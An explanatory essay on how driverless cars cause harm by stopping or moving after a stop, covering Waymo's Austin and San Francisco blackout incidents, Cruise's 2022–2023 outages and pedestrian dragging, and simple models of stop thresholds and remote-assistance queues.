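# When stopping an AI system causes harm: stalled robotaxis and critical services

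## What counts as a stop, and how a stop can do harm

An automated system stops when it ceases its normal task, whether because a person ordered it to, a protective device acted or something broke. Engineers usually treat stopping as the safe response to a problem, and most of the time they are right. For example, a saw that halts when its guard opens prevents injuries. In some settings, though, stopping itself causes harm. A driverless car that stops in the street can delay an ambulance. Chemical plants can be more dangerous while shutting down or restarting than while running, and a medical device that stops leaves its patient without whatever it was supplying.

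The ambulance case happened in Austin, Texas, on March 1, 2026. The first 911 call about a mass shooting near West Sixth Street came at 1:58am. An emergency medical services commander told city council committees that about eight minutes later, a driverless taxi run by Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance responding to the shooting. The ambulance took another route, and city officials said the blockage did not affect patient care. Minutes later, ambulances backed up behind four or five Waymo cars at a nearby junction. Police and firefighters tried to wave the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. According to The Austin Chronicle, the cars moved after the responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance staff. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) explained that these staff advise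 a car when it asks for help but do not drive it.

A bystander's video appears to show the Nueces Street blockage. As Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) describes it, the car inches forward while an ambulance tries to pass, a police officer talks to the company through the car's speaker, and after at least a minute the car drives off into a parking garage. The car hit nobody, and *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of similar incidents, points out that little about such a case counts as a failure under a safety framework built around avoiding collisions.

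In July 2026 the US vehicle safety agency, NHTSA, issued a public call to action over a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) quotes the agency's letter, which described the inability to respond properly to emergency scenes as a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a design that falls short even when no part of it has broken.

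### Stopped and safe

When a system cannot continue its normal task, it moves to another condition, called its fallback state. A fallback state is a safe state if the hazards the system itself poses in it are acceptably low, which depends on the surroundings.

In a lift, springs press the brake shut and electricity holds it open, so when the power fails the brake clamps and the lift stays where it is. This is fail-safe design, in which a fault leads to a stopped or de-energised state. The passengers may be frightened, but they will be fine for an hour or so. The same stop is dangerous if the building is on fire or one of them is having a heart attack.

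An airliner at cruising altitude has no safe way to stop. Its designers have to make it fail-operational, meaning the essential function continues after a fault, perhaps at reduced performance. A twin-engine jet that loses one engine flies on the other to an airport, and the crew can switch everything off only once it is on the ground.

A car in a traffic lane falls between the two. It can stop at almost any moment, but it stops in a space that other people are using, some of them at speed, so the right stop depends on the road. Connected Automated Driving's glossary entry *Minimal risk condition* gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might steer to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow town shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might halt at once.

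To stop safely, a car must still be able to drive to the shoulder after a fault, so it has to be fail-operational for a short time. Designers make this possible with a second computer, a backup power supply or a "limp-home" mode that restricts speed and steering. These only have to work until the car reaches a safer place to stop.

### The minimal risk condition

The driving industry calls its intended stopped state the "minimal risk condition". SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines it as "a stable, stopped condition". A person or an automated system may bring the vehicle to this condition to reduce the risk of a crash when a journey cannot or should not continue. J3016 also sets out the levels of driving automation. At Level 3, the car may need a person to take over and bring it to this condition, while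 at Level 4, the level of a robotaxi that drives itself within a defined area, the system must be able to do so alone.

Crashes are the only harm in that definition. J3016 also allows a stop within the car's current path, with leaving the lane as a more extensive alternative, so a car that stops in front of an ambulance can satisfy the definition. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, is a little wider. It covers reducing the risk of "a collision or other loss", and a delayed ambulance could plausibly count as other loss.

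The word "minimal" can make a minimal risk condition sound safer than it is. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) describes the condition as the least risky state available in the situation, which may still be unsafe. SAE J3016 is a vocabulary, and the scope of its latest edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), states that the document is not a safety standard. Problems arise when people treat reaching the condition as proof that the car has done enough.

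In a 2022 piece for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered whether standing in an active lane should count at all, and proposed splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the best the car can achieve given everything that has gone wrong, including faults in its own driving system. The expected condition is what a working driving system should achieve in that vehicle on that road. If the driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, or a blizzard closes the road, the two conditions are the same: the car stops in the lane, turns on its flashers and calls for help. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be all that is attainable, but the expected condition is still stopping on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed even if it reached the attainable condition.

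Smith argues for the split because the definition is otherwise circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given car can reach, every car that stops anywhere has reached it, and the line between Level 3 and Level 4 disappears. That seems right. He concedes that it is hard to say where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, for example whether a brake actuator is part of the system. His expected condition, like SAE's, is also limited to crashes, so a car parked out of traffic but across the doors of a fire station would arguably meet it.

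### Four kinds of stop

Whether a system should have stopped is a separate question from where it ends up. A justified stop is a response to a real danger. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to break off a journey, including a hardware fault, a lost radio link, flash ice, local fog and violent occupants.

A false stop is a stop when continuing would have been safe. J3016 gives an example in its definition of remote assistance. A car detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, and halts. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The false stop was reasonable, because on the sensor data alone the object might have been solid. Whether a stop is false depends on the actual conditions, not on what the system could have known about them, so even a very good system will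 make some false stops.

A malicious stop is one that somebody causes in order to disrupt or harm. Kröger and Brettin include cyber attacks on their list, but there are also cruder methods, such as standing in front of a driverless car to keep it from moving. The car is right not to run that person over, so stopping can be the right response even when somebody forces the stop maliciously.

The last kind of stop is justified but badly carried out. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars reasonably pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. A much worse case occurred in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off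 again to pull over because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this second movement was meant to reach a minimal risk condition.

The car on Nueces Street is harder to classify. It was attempting a U-turn close to an active shooting, and a bystander's video is not enough to determine whether the car could have completed the turn safely.

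### How the harm comes about

The most obvious way a stopped system does harm is by blocking someone's way, as happened in Austin. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that stalled Waymo cars also blocked traffic during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. The people harmed are outside the system and often unknown to its operator.

A stop can also do harm by withdrawing a service that people depend on, even if the stopped machine is in nobody's way. An empty lift that stops on the ground floor still strands a wheelchair user on the tenth. A ventilator or a power station matters mostly for the service it provides, so stopping one may be disastrous for the people it served even if the stopped machine is itself safe.

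The transition from driving to standing still can be more dangerous than either state. The Cruise car was stationary before and after its pullover, and it dragged the pedestrian during the maneuver. Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who may be underneath it. Kröger and Brettin found that European and American rules, and the main technical standards, describe how a car should reach its minimal risk condition but largely leave its return to traffic unspecified. EU rules require confirmation that the cause of the stop has gone, but they contain no procedure for a car whose fault persists. That car must stay on the shoulder, drive elsewhere with the fault or wait for someone to remove it.

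Finally, a stop can hand control to people who are not ready for it. A Level 3 car that asks its user to take over keeps driving for at least several seconds, but the user may have spent the previous half hour on something else. Kröger and Brettin expect remote staff to make more errors when a sudden heavy demand follows a long idle stretch, particularly if they look after several vehicles at once or have incomplete data. The researchers infer this from earlier studies of operators and did not count errors themselves, but it fits what is known about monotonous monitoring work. In Austin, the task of taking over fell to police officers and firefighters who were responding to a mass shooting.

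### When a stop is worth its cost

If stopping has a cost, a system needs some rule for when to pay it. Suppose the system suspects a danger, and the probability that the danger is real is p. Continuing costs H if the danger is real and nothing if it is not, so on average it costs p × H. Stopping costs S either way. Stopping is the better choice when p × H is greater than S, which is the same as

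p > S/H.

Suppose H is 1,000, in any units, since only the ratio of S to H matters. On a quiet street, where a halted car is a small nuisance, S might be 1, which makes the threshold 0.1%. On a street that ambulances need, S might be 50, which raises the threshold to 5%. If the estimated chance of danger is 1%, the car should stop on the quiet street but carry on, with care, on the other. For the airliner in mid-air, S is larger than H for nearly any fault, so the threshold is above 100% and no degree of suspicion justifies switching off the engines.

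The same numbers determine how many false stops to tolerate. Of the stops made right at the 0.1% threshold, 999 in every 1,000 will be false, and they are still worth making. At a 5% threshold, 19 in every 20 will be false. To judge whether a system is badly tuned, one therefore has to know how much harm each false stop did, as well as how many there were.

This simplified rule assumes that a stop removes the danger completely. If it removes only half, the threshold doubles, to 10% in the ambulance example. S also grows while the car stands there, and p may fall as the car learns more, so a stop that was right at first can be wrong two minutes later. The rule is hard to apply in practice because S depends on things the car may not perceive, such as an ambulance two streets away.

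Designers who leave S out are in effect setting it to zero, which makes the threshold zero too, so any suspicion is enough to stop. If the true S is 50 and the suspicion is 1%, each stop does 50 in harm to avert an expected loss of 10. Tandon and colleagues trace the habit to two assumptions behind the minimal risk condition, that less motion means less risk and that the surroundings will adapt to a stationary vehicle. Incentives probably contribute, because a crash has a victim and a responsible company, while the harm from a blocked street is spread over strangers and rarely traced back.

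A system can also be too reluctant to stop. Koopman conjectures that heavy criticism of robotaxis stranded in traffic may have encouraged design decisions like the one that made the Cruise car move again so quickly. Just after a car hits something that may be a person, p is high and H is enormous, and blocking a lane for a minute while a remote assistant checks does little harm by comparison.

AI systems still need a way to stop. With H at 1,000 and S at 50, if a car judges there is a 50% chance of a person ahead, stopping does 50 units of harm and driving on does 500 on average. The rule favors making stops less harmful through a better fallback state, especially where many units may stop at once. If pulling into a side street cuts S from 50 to 5, the threshold for stopping drops from a 5% chance of a person ahead to 0.5%.

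## Cruise in San Francisco, 2022 to 2023

Cruise started in San Francisco in 2013 and became part of General Motors in 2016. It began offering driverless rides in the city in September 2021 and charging for them in June 2022. General Motors has since closed the robotaxi business. In 2022 and 2023, dozens of Cruise's cars caused trouble by stopping and staying where they were. Another stopped and then moved again, dragging the pedestrian in October 2023.

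### Losing contact with the fleet

On the evening of May 18, 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes while its cars sat stopped in the street. According to internal documents described in WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022), staff could not see where the cars were, talk to riders, or remotely guide stopped cars to the side of the road. A Cruise spokesperson said the cars had been able to move over using the company's fallback systems, which seems inconsistent with the documents.

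On June 28, nearly 60 cars stopped working over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a Cruise server. As many as 20 of them jammed part of downtown, some stopped in crosswalks. According to an eyewitness account in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 253*, the cars sat at one corner for about two hours. Elsewhere in the city, Cruise cars boxed in a motorist and a paratransit bus, and the motorist escaped by driving over the curbs of the median. WIRED found no injuries from the outages.

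A broken sensor can leave one car blocking a street, but a fault in a server that a whole fleet relies on can cause a simultaneous stop, in which many units stop at once from a shared cause. Cruise's cars halted when they lost a server, even though they carried their own driving computers. One plausible reason is that a car without a link cannot get remote help. California also required operators to certify that they had a two-way link to each driverless car, and Bryant Walker Smith told WIRED that losing that link might breach Cruise's permits.

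The lost connection also prevented remote staff from clearing the streets as they usually did. When remote staff cannot reach a car, someone has to retrieve it in person. Cruise later told state regulators that it had done this 177 times, taking 14 minutes on average. If 60 cars stalled at once and ten crews each needed 14 minutes per car, the last cars would wait 84 minutes. In total, the cars would block streets for 3.5 times as long as if each had stalled on a separate night.

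In May 2022, an anonymous Cruise employee wrote to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services. The employee alleged that the company lost contact with its cars "with regularity" and sometimes needed tow trucks to recover them. Just over two weeks after the May 18 outage, the CPUC allowed Cruise to charge for rides.

### North Beach and the music festival

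On August 10, 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The next night, ten Cruise cars stalled on narrow streets in the North Beach neighborhood. Cruise blamed Outside Lands, a music festival more than four miles away, for overloading the mobile network. The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach* quotes a Cruise manager telling Aaron Peskin, a city supervisor, that the festival had affected remote staff's ability to route cars. Police confirmed the network trouble, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023).

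A few days later, Cruise changed its account. In KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023), the company said a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for instructions. More pedestrians then got in its way, and other Cruise cars queued behind it. The jam took about 15 minutes to clear. Cruise still said limited bandwidth had delayed its remote staff's guidance to several cars.

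The two accounts differ about what caused the first stop, but they agree that a poor connection slowed the recovery. If the second account is right, a pedestrian maliciously stopped one car, and the blockage grew to ten because the others had lined up behind it. More network capacity would not have prevented that stop, but it might have shortened the jam. Peskin replied that however the cars got stuck, remote staff could not reach them in time to move them. Cruise's own statements support this.

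Several more cars stalled near the festival itself. Fortune (2023) reported that a police officer took control of one and drove it out of the way but could not do the same with the others, and the street had to close. In October, SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023), a presentation by the county transportation authority and other city agencies, listed three things that could stall many cars during a disaster: power cuts that affect traffic signals, mobile network outages and software failures across a fleet.

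### The fire department's reports

By August 8, 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had 55 written reports of driverless cars interfering with its work, most of them from May onward, according to Mission Local (2023). They cover Waymo's cars as well as Cruise's. The city's fire, police and transport officials, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, put the number for 2023 at about 50 and divided the incidents into five types, two involving stops and three involving driving. Examples of each appear in the reports that Mission Local published:

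| Type of interference | Example from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Stop: blocking a fire station | June 7: a driverless car kept an engine in its station, and Waymo's remote staff took over eight minutes to get it moved |
| Stop: blocking the way to an emergency | March 21: a Waymo car turned in front of a fire engine running lights and sirens, then stopped for about a minute |
| Driving: hitting or nearly hitting crews or equipment | May 9: a Cruise car ran over hoses outside a station and did several thousand dollars of damage |
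| Driving: entering an active scene | January 24: a Cruise car drove up to an outdoor fire and stopped on a hose, between the firefighters and their engine |
| Driving: unpredictable movement near a scene | March 21: a Waymo car let a fire truck pass, then swerved and accelerated toward its rear bumper |

In some of the "driving" incidents, the car also caused harm by stopping. The car on the hose stood there for several minutes before firefighters reached an operator through its intercom, and several more before it moved. On July 26, a Cruise car stopped next to a fire engine at a working fire and stayed for about 30 minutes.

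A car could also cause harm by moving again after it stopped. A June 2022 San Francisco Fire Department report described a driverless car that stopped completely in front of water-filled hoses at a fire, then accelerated to 10 or 15 mph and drove over them. Driving over a hose can burst it and cut off the water.

Remote assistance was often too slow to help fire crews. On May 9, a Waymo car blocked a fire truck from backing into its station, and a Waymo attendant told a firefighter that neither of them could move the car. The car's window closed while they were still talking, and the truck drove around the block to let the car out. The fire department's deputy chief told regulators that most firefighters do not carry phones on emergency calls. In July, one crew put a traffic cone on a Cruise car's hood to hold it still and refused to remove the cone until someone from the company arrived.

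The most reports in a single day, four, came on March 21, when a windstorm felled a record number of trees in the city. One day is weak evidence, but it fits a worrying pattern in which debris and fallen wires disrupt the cars when blocking an emergency vehicle would do the most harm.

The reports are one side's account, and firefighters wrote them when they had the time and inclination. In a motion asking the CPUC to suspend its approval, San Francisco (2023) argued that the reports probably undercount such incidents, since no rule required the companies to report them. The reports also cannot show which company was worse per mile driven.

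The city and Cruise disagreed about how much a delay matters. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the CPUC in August 2023 that a fire can double in size in a minute, as San Francisco (2023) recounted in its application for a rehearing. A month later Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, described the issue as "a 15-minute traffic delay" set against a large public benefit. Delays spread even without an emergency, and a study of the city's Market Street subway found that a 15-minute blockage caused two and a half hours of further disruption. Vogt's figure is reasonable for one car on an ordinary street, but a few stops cause most of the harm, and an average doesn't show them.

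### The ambulance on August 14

The fire department linked one of these delays to a death. On August 14, 2023, an ambulance crew was trying to leave the scene where a vehicle had struck a pedestrian in the SoMa neighborhood. According to the department's report, as summarized in The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023), two Cruise cars had stopped in the right two lanes of a four-lane, one-way street, and a police vehicle in another lane had to move before the ambulance could get out. The patient died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching the hospital. The department wrote that the delay, however small, "contributed to a poor patient outcome" (quoted in Information Age).

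Cruise denied blocking the ambulance. Its spokesperson said that one of the cars had left the scene and that traffic could still pass the other on the right. In the statement quoted by FireRescue1, she added that other vehicles, including another ambulance, did.

These accounts can be partly reconciled. If the car in the far right lane was the one that left, its lane would have been open, and the dispute would be about how soon it left and whether the ambulance crew could see and use the gap. The evidence favors Cruise on the more serious charge, that the delay contributed to the man's death. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 563* notes that a city bus with a human driver had hit him, and that city officials later said the delay did not contribute to his death. This doesn't settle whether the cars delayed the ambulance.

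### October 2, 2023, second by second

The most detailed account of the pedestrian dragging comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) released Exponent's analysis with heavy redactions, alongside a review of Cruise's dealings with regulators by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, complained that the redactions hid even the number of cameras on the car. The independent analysis in Koopman's paper relies on the same documents, so it does not separately confirm the facts.

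At about 9:29pm, the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light on the approach to Market Street. When the light turned green, both drove toward a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event | Speed of Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal | about 5.5 mph |
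| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She pauses in the Nissan's lane | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet before the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her, and a wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
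| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It comes to its final stop | 0 |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. To avoid her completely, the car would have had to start braking the instant she landed in its lane, and people take at least 1.1 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. Koopman replies that a computer should react faster than a person, and that this one had earlier warnings. It was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths led to a collision, but the software checked only whether either would enter the car's path. The car had also accelerated while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. His case that the car should have braked earlier seems strong,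 but it is less clear that this would have prevented the impact altogether.

The second movement is much harder to defend. After a collision, the software estimated which side of the car had been hit from where it had last tracked the object. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the programmed response to a side impact was to pull over in the outermost lane.

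The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the place where it had stopped. The car would probably have stayed there if the software had located the impact correctly or if the map had been right. The software's failure to recognize the woman as a person did not affect the decision to move, because its rules already treated any object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

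Cruise had a five-level scale for faults in its cars. At level 1, a car finished its shift and then went for service. At level 3, it pulled over. At level 4, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as junctions, and at level 5 it stopped quickly in its lane. The levels were based on how well the car could still drive. This car was working well, so nothing on the scale prevented it from pulling over.

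As the car dragged the woman, her body resisted its motion and one rear wheel began turning at a different speed from the others. The software registered this as a fault in the car and began to stop 5.8 seconds after the impact. It never recognized that someone was underneath. Koopman notes that without the fault, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

### Koopman's criticism of the minimal risk condition

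The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for the intended stopped state. Koopman objects that moving to reach that state is itself risky after a collision. The car's information about its surroundings is least reliable then, and its sensors cover the space beneath and right beside it poorly. Pulling over is usually sensible when a sensor is failing and nothing is around the car. Koopman also faults the software for "forgetting" the woman. It had detected her being hit a few feet away, so losing track of her should have been a reason to assume she was still close.

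He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if it blocks the road. After this collision, Cruise's staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving. If it had waited about three seconds longer, a person would have been connected before it set off. That person would still have needed time to understand the scene, but they would have had a good chance of noticing the woman, because a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

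A car that waits for a remote assistant depends on the same kind of link that failed in 2022. If the link is down after a minor scrape, the car may block a lane until someone arrives. But collisions are far rarer than ordinary pauses in traffic, so requiring this wait only after collisions would add few stalls.

In the stalls of 2022 and in North Beach, cars caused trouble by stopping in place, and moving them to the curb would have helped. On October 2, 2023, a car dragged a pedestrian when it left a stop to reach a supposedly safer one, and she would not have been dragged if it had stayed put. So neither "clear the lane" nor "stay where you are" works as a general rule. A car that has lost its connection to its server but can still see an empty curb should usually pull over, but a car that has just hit something and cannot tell where that thing is should not move.

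### What regulators did

Regulators had begun to restrict Cruise before October. On August 17, 2023, one of its cars collided with a fire truck that was responding to an emergency. After this and the other incidents that month, Cruise agreed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to halve its operating fleet. On October 16, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

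The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It accused the company of failing to disclose the pullover and the dragging when they met on October 3. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by then. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise played or tried to play the full video for officials, but that a bad internet connection probably disrupted it in three meetings. It also found that Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging to the DMV, but it found no proof that Cruise intended to deceive regulators. Koopman thinks this failure to disclose, more than the crash, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations.

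Cruise then paused its driverless service nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to fix their software. On December 1, the CPUC ordered the company to show why it should not be penalized for giving incomplete information. By January 2024, according to Cruise, the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened investigations or inquiries.

The stalls had much weaker consequences. In August 2023, city officials told the CPUC that California had no standards limiting how often driverless cars could obstruct emergency crews and collected no data on how often this happened. Three days later, the CPUC approved Cruise's expansion without adding any such standards. Specific rules on how driverless cars must respond to police and firefighters came only after Cruise's cars were off the streets.

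## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation belonging to the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there. Unlike Cruise's fleet when it stalled in 2022, Waymo's cars could still contact the company, but for part of the evening they sent more requests for help than its staff could answer.

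### The day by the clock

Most of the public evidence about timing comes from two filings with the CPUC, which the table combines. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that Waymo declined on January 9 to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the number in a written answer. The city responded on February 13 with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also covers the police, fire and emergency management departments.

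| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00pm | Waymo detects the first dark traffic signals |
| 2:18pm | Dispatchers send firefighters to the substation. The first crew arrives at 2:20pm, finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it to make room for other units |
| About 3:00pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities are losing power. Dispatchers start calling its hotline for first responders |
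| About 5:00pm | Requests for remote assistance climb well above normal |
| 5:14pm | Dispatchers send an ambulance toward Natoma and 7th streets. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:28pm | City staff call the hotline to have that car moved |
| 5:32pm | Dispatchers send firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city messages driverless car companies to avoid the area. The first crew arrives at 5:36pm |
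| 5:43pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is fully blocking Grant Avenue and holding up another fire unit |
| 5:53pm | A dispatcher is still on hold about the Grant Avenue car |
| 5:55pm | Waymo suspends its ride service. City staff call again about the ambulance, asking when a field team will arrive |
| 6:00 to 8:00pm | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day |

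According to the city, the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city did not report what happened to the patient, and it conceded that the effects of stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. But staff were still trying to get this car moved 27 minutes after their first call, so it probably caused most of the delay. The Grant Avenue car did less harm because one crew had already reached the fire.

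Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline between about 3pm and 8pm, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and one call took 53 minutes. The dispatch center handled 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. On June 8, 2025, dispatchers had also spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. A state law now requires companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

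Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, and that the problems began when requests surged at about 5pm. But firefighters had to move the car at the substation more than two and a half hours before that, so the surge cannot explain it.

### Why the cars waited

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes the software first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for an answer, which usually comes quickly. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published after the blackout, Waymo explained that it had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. It also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

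On most days only a few signals are out, and a handful of cars request guidance about them. On December 20, cars in many parts of the city requested this guidance at the same time, and they all depended on the same pool of people. This was a simultaneous stop, even though the cars' computers, sensors and radio links were working. Many of the individual stops were probably false stops, since nearly all the cars later drove on by themselves. Each stop was still reasonable for the individual car, because a dark junction full of impatient drivers is dangerous.

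The cars also got in each other's way. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymo cars had crowded the junction outside his apartment, and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up.

### What the 1,593 figure counts

According to Waymo, 829 of its cars were in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11pm. They had 1,593 stoppage events, which the CPUC defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended when the car drove on autonomously. In the rest, someone had to collect the car.

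Press and official accounts have mistaken the 1,593 events for a count of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and SFCTA (2026), summarizing the same city hearing, also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. At most 829 cars can have stalled, which works out to about two events per car. Republic World (2025) reported that Waymo's whole fleet, spread over five metropolitan areas, was only a little over 2,500 cars at the time.

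The disruption was still serious by the correct figure. If every event had lasted only the minimum two minutes, the cars would have stood still for a total of 53 hours. The real total is higher, but the public cannot calculate it because Waymo treats the details of each event as confidential. Waymo objects that the count includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as a car waiting at a congested merge, and that some of the cars it collected were parked out of the way. This objection is fair, and it is also a good reason to publish the location and length of each stop, as the city has asked.

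Waymo and the city disagree about how many cars police and firefighters had to move themselves. Waymo knows of two cases. The city found at least four and thinks it missed others because its staff were too busy to write them down. Waymo's count ends at 11pm and the city's at midnight, which might explain some of the difference. Waymo's lower count is odd, because a company would normally know when somebody takes over one of its cars. Comparing the incidents one by one should settle the disagreement.

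### Trouble after the suspension

The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a quarter involved more than one car. In seven incidents, stalled Waymo cars blocked the city's Muni buses or trains, delaying one by 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6pm and 8pm, after Waymo had suspended service.

Waymo wrote in its blog post that pausing the service and parking the cars ensured that they did not add to congestion or obstruct emergency vehicles at the peak of the recovery effort. The city's records make this hard to believe. Suspending rides stops new trips but does not take cars off the street. Cars on their way to a depot still had to cross dark junctions, which could generate more requests, and cars already waiting in the queue stayed where they were. Some of the evening reports may describe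 stalls that began earlier, but dispatchers kept calling the hotline until about 8pm, so the problem was not over at 5:55pm.

### A queue, with made-up numbers

An illustrative calculation shows how a modest change in conditions can overwhelm remote staff. Only the number of cars in it comes from the blackout.

Suppose N cars each drive for Z minutes, send a request, and then stand for W minutes until they have an answer. Each car sends one request every Z + W minutes, so together they send N/(Z + W) requests a minute. There are c assistants, who need D minutes per request. If they are all busy, they answer c/D requests a minute. Once the queue has settled, the two rates are equal:

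N/(Z + W) = c/D, which gives W = ND/c − Z.

With N = 829, Z = 10 and c = 70, if a request takes one minute, each car waits 1.8 minutes and about 130 cars are standing still at any moment. If a request takes two minutes, perhaps because the junctions are more chaotic, the wait is more than seven times as long, at 13.7 minutes, and about 480 cars are standing still.

On a quiet day, when cars might drive for an hour between requests, the same cars would keep only 27 assistants busy, even at two minutes per request. A company could therefore have more than twice the staff it normally needs and still fail badly in a blackout. If all the signals went out at once, roughly 300 cars would be waiting after only ten minutes. Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after the surge in requests, which was a long time by comparison.

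According to the formula, Waymo could nearly eliminate the queue in the two-minute case by doubling the assistants to 140, taking half the cars off the road, or changing the software so that cars drive 22 minutes between requests instead of 10. A company cannot easily find 70 more trained assistants on a Saturday afternoon, so the other two options look more practical.

A better rule for when to ask for confirmation would also help. The S/H threshold from section one rises with the wait. Say H, the harm from driving into a real danger, is again 1,000 and each minute of blocking a junction adds 1 to S. With a 1.8-minute wait, a car should ask if it sees more than a 0.18% chance of danger. With a 13.7-minute wait, the threshold is 1.37%. A car that puts the chance at 0.5% should therefore ask if the wait is 1.8 minutes, but take its turn and go if the wait is 13.7 minutes. To follow this rule,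 the car needs to know how long the confirmation queue is.

The real backlog was milder than the 13.7-minute example. In that example, the assistants answer 35 requests a minute and each counts as a stoppage event, so the fleet would reach 1,593 events in about 46 minutes. Waymo's cars took up to 11 hours to reach that number. The 829 cars were not all in the area at once, and most of them probably sent requests less often than every ten minutes.

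### How many people were answering

Waymo (2026) said in a February post about its remote assistance that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time. KQED's report that the company "employs 70 remote operators" for about 3,000 cars makes this sound like the total workforce. Keeping one position staffed around the clock takes at least four people working 40-hour weeks, so the total is probably closer to 300.

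Seventy assistants on duty for 3,000 cars is one for every 43. They serve all of Waymo's cities, so the queue example's assumption that all 70 were available to San Francisco is generous. With a proportional share of 19 assistants for the 829 cars, the wait would be more than half an hour even at one minute per request. The figure of 70 also dates from two months after the blackout, and Waymo's staffing on December 20 may have been different.

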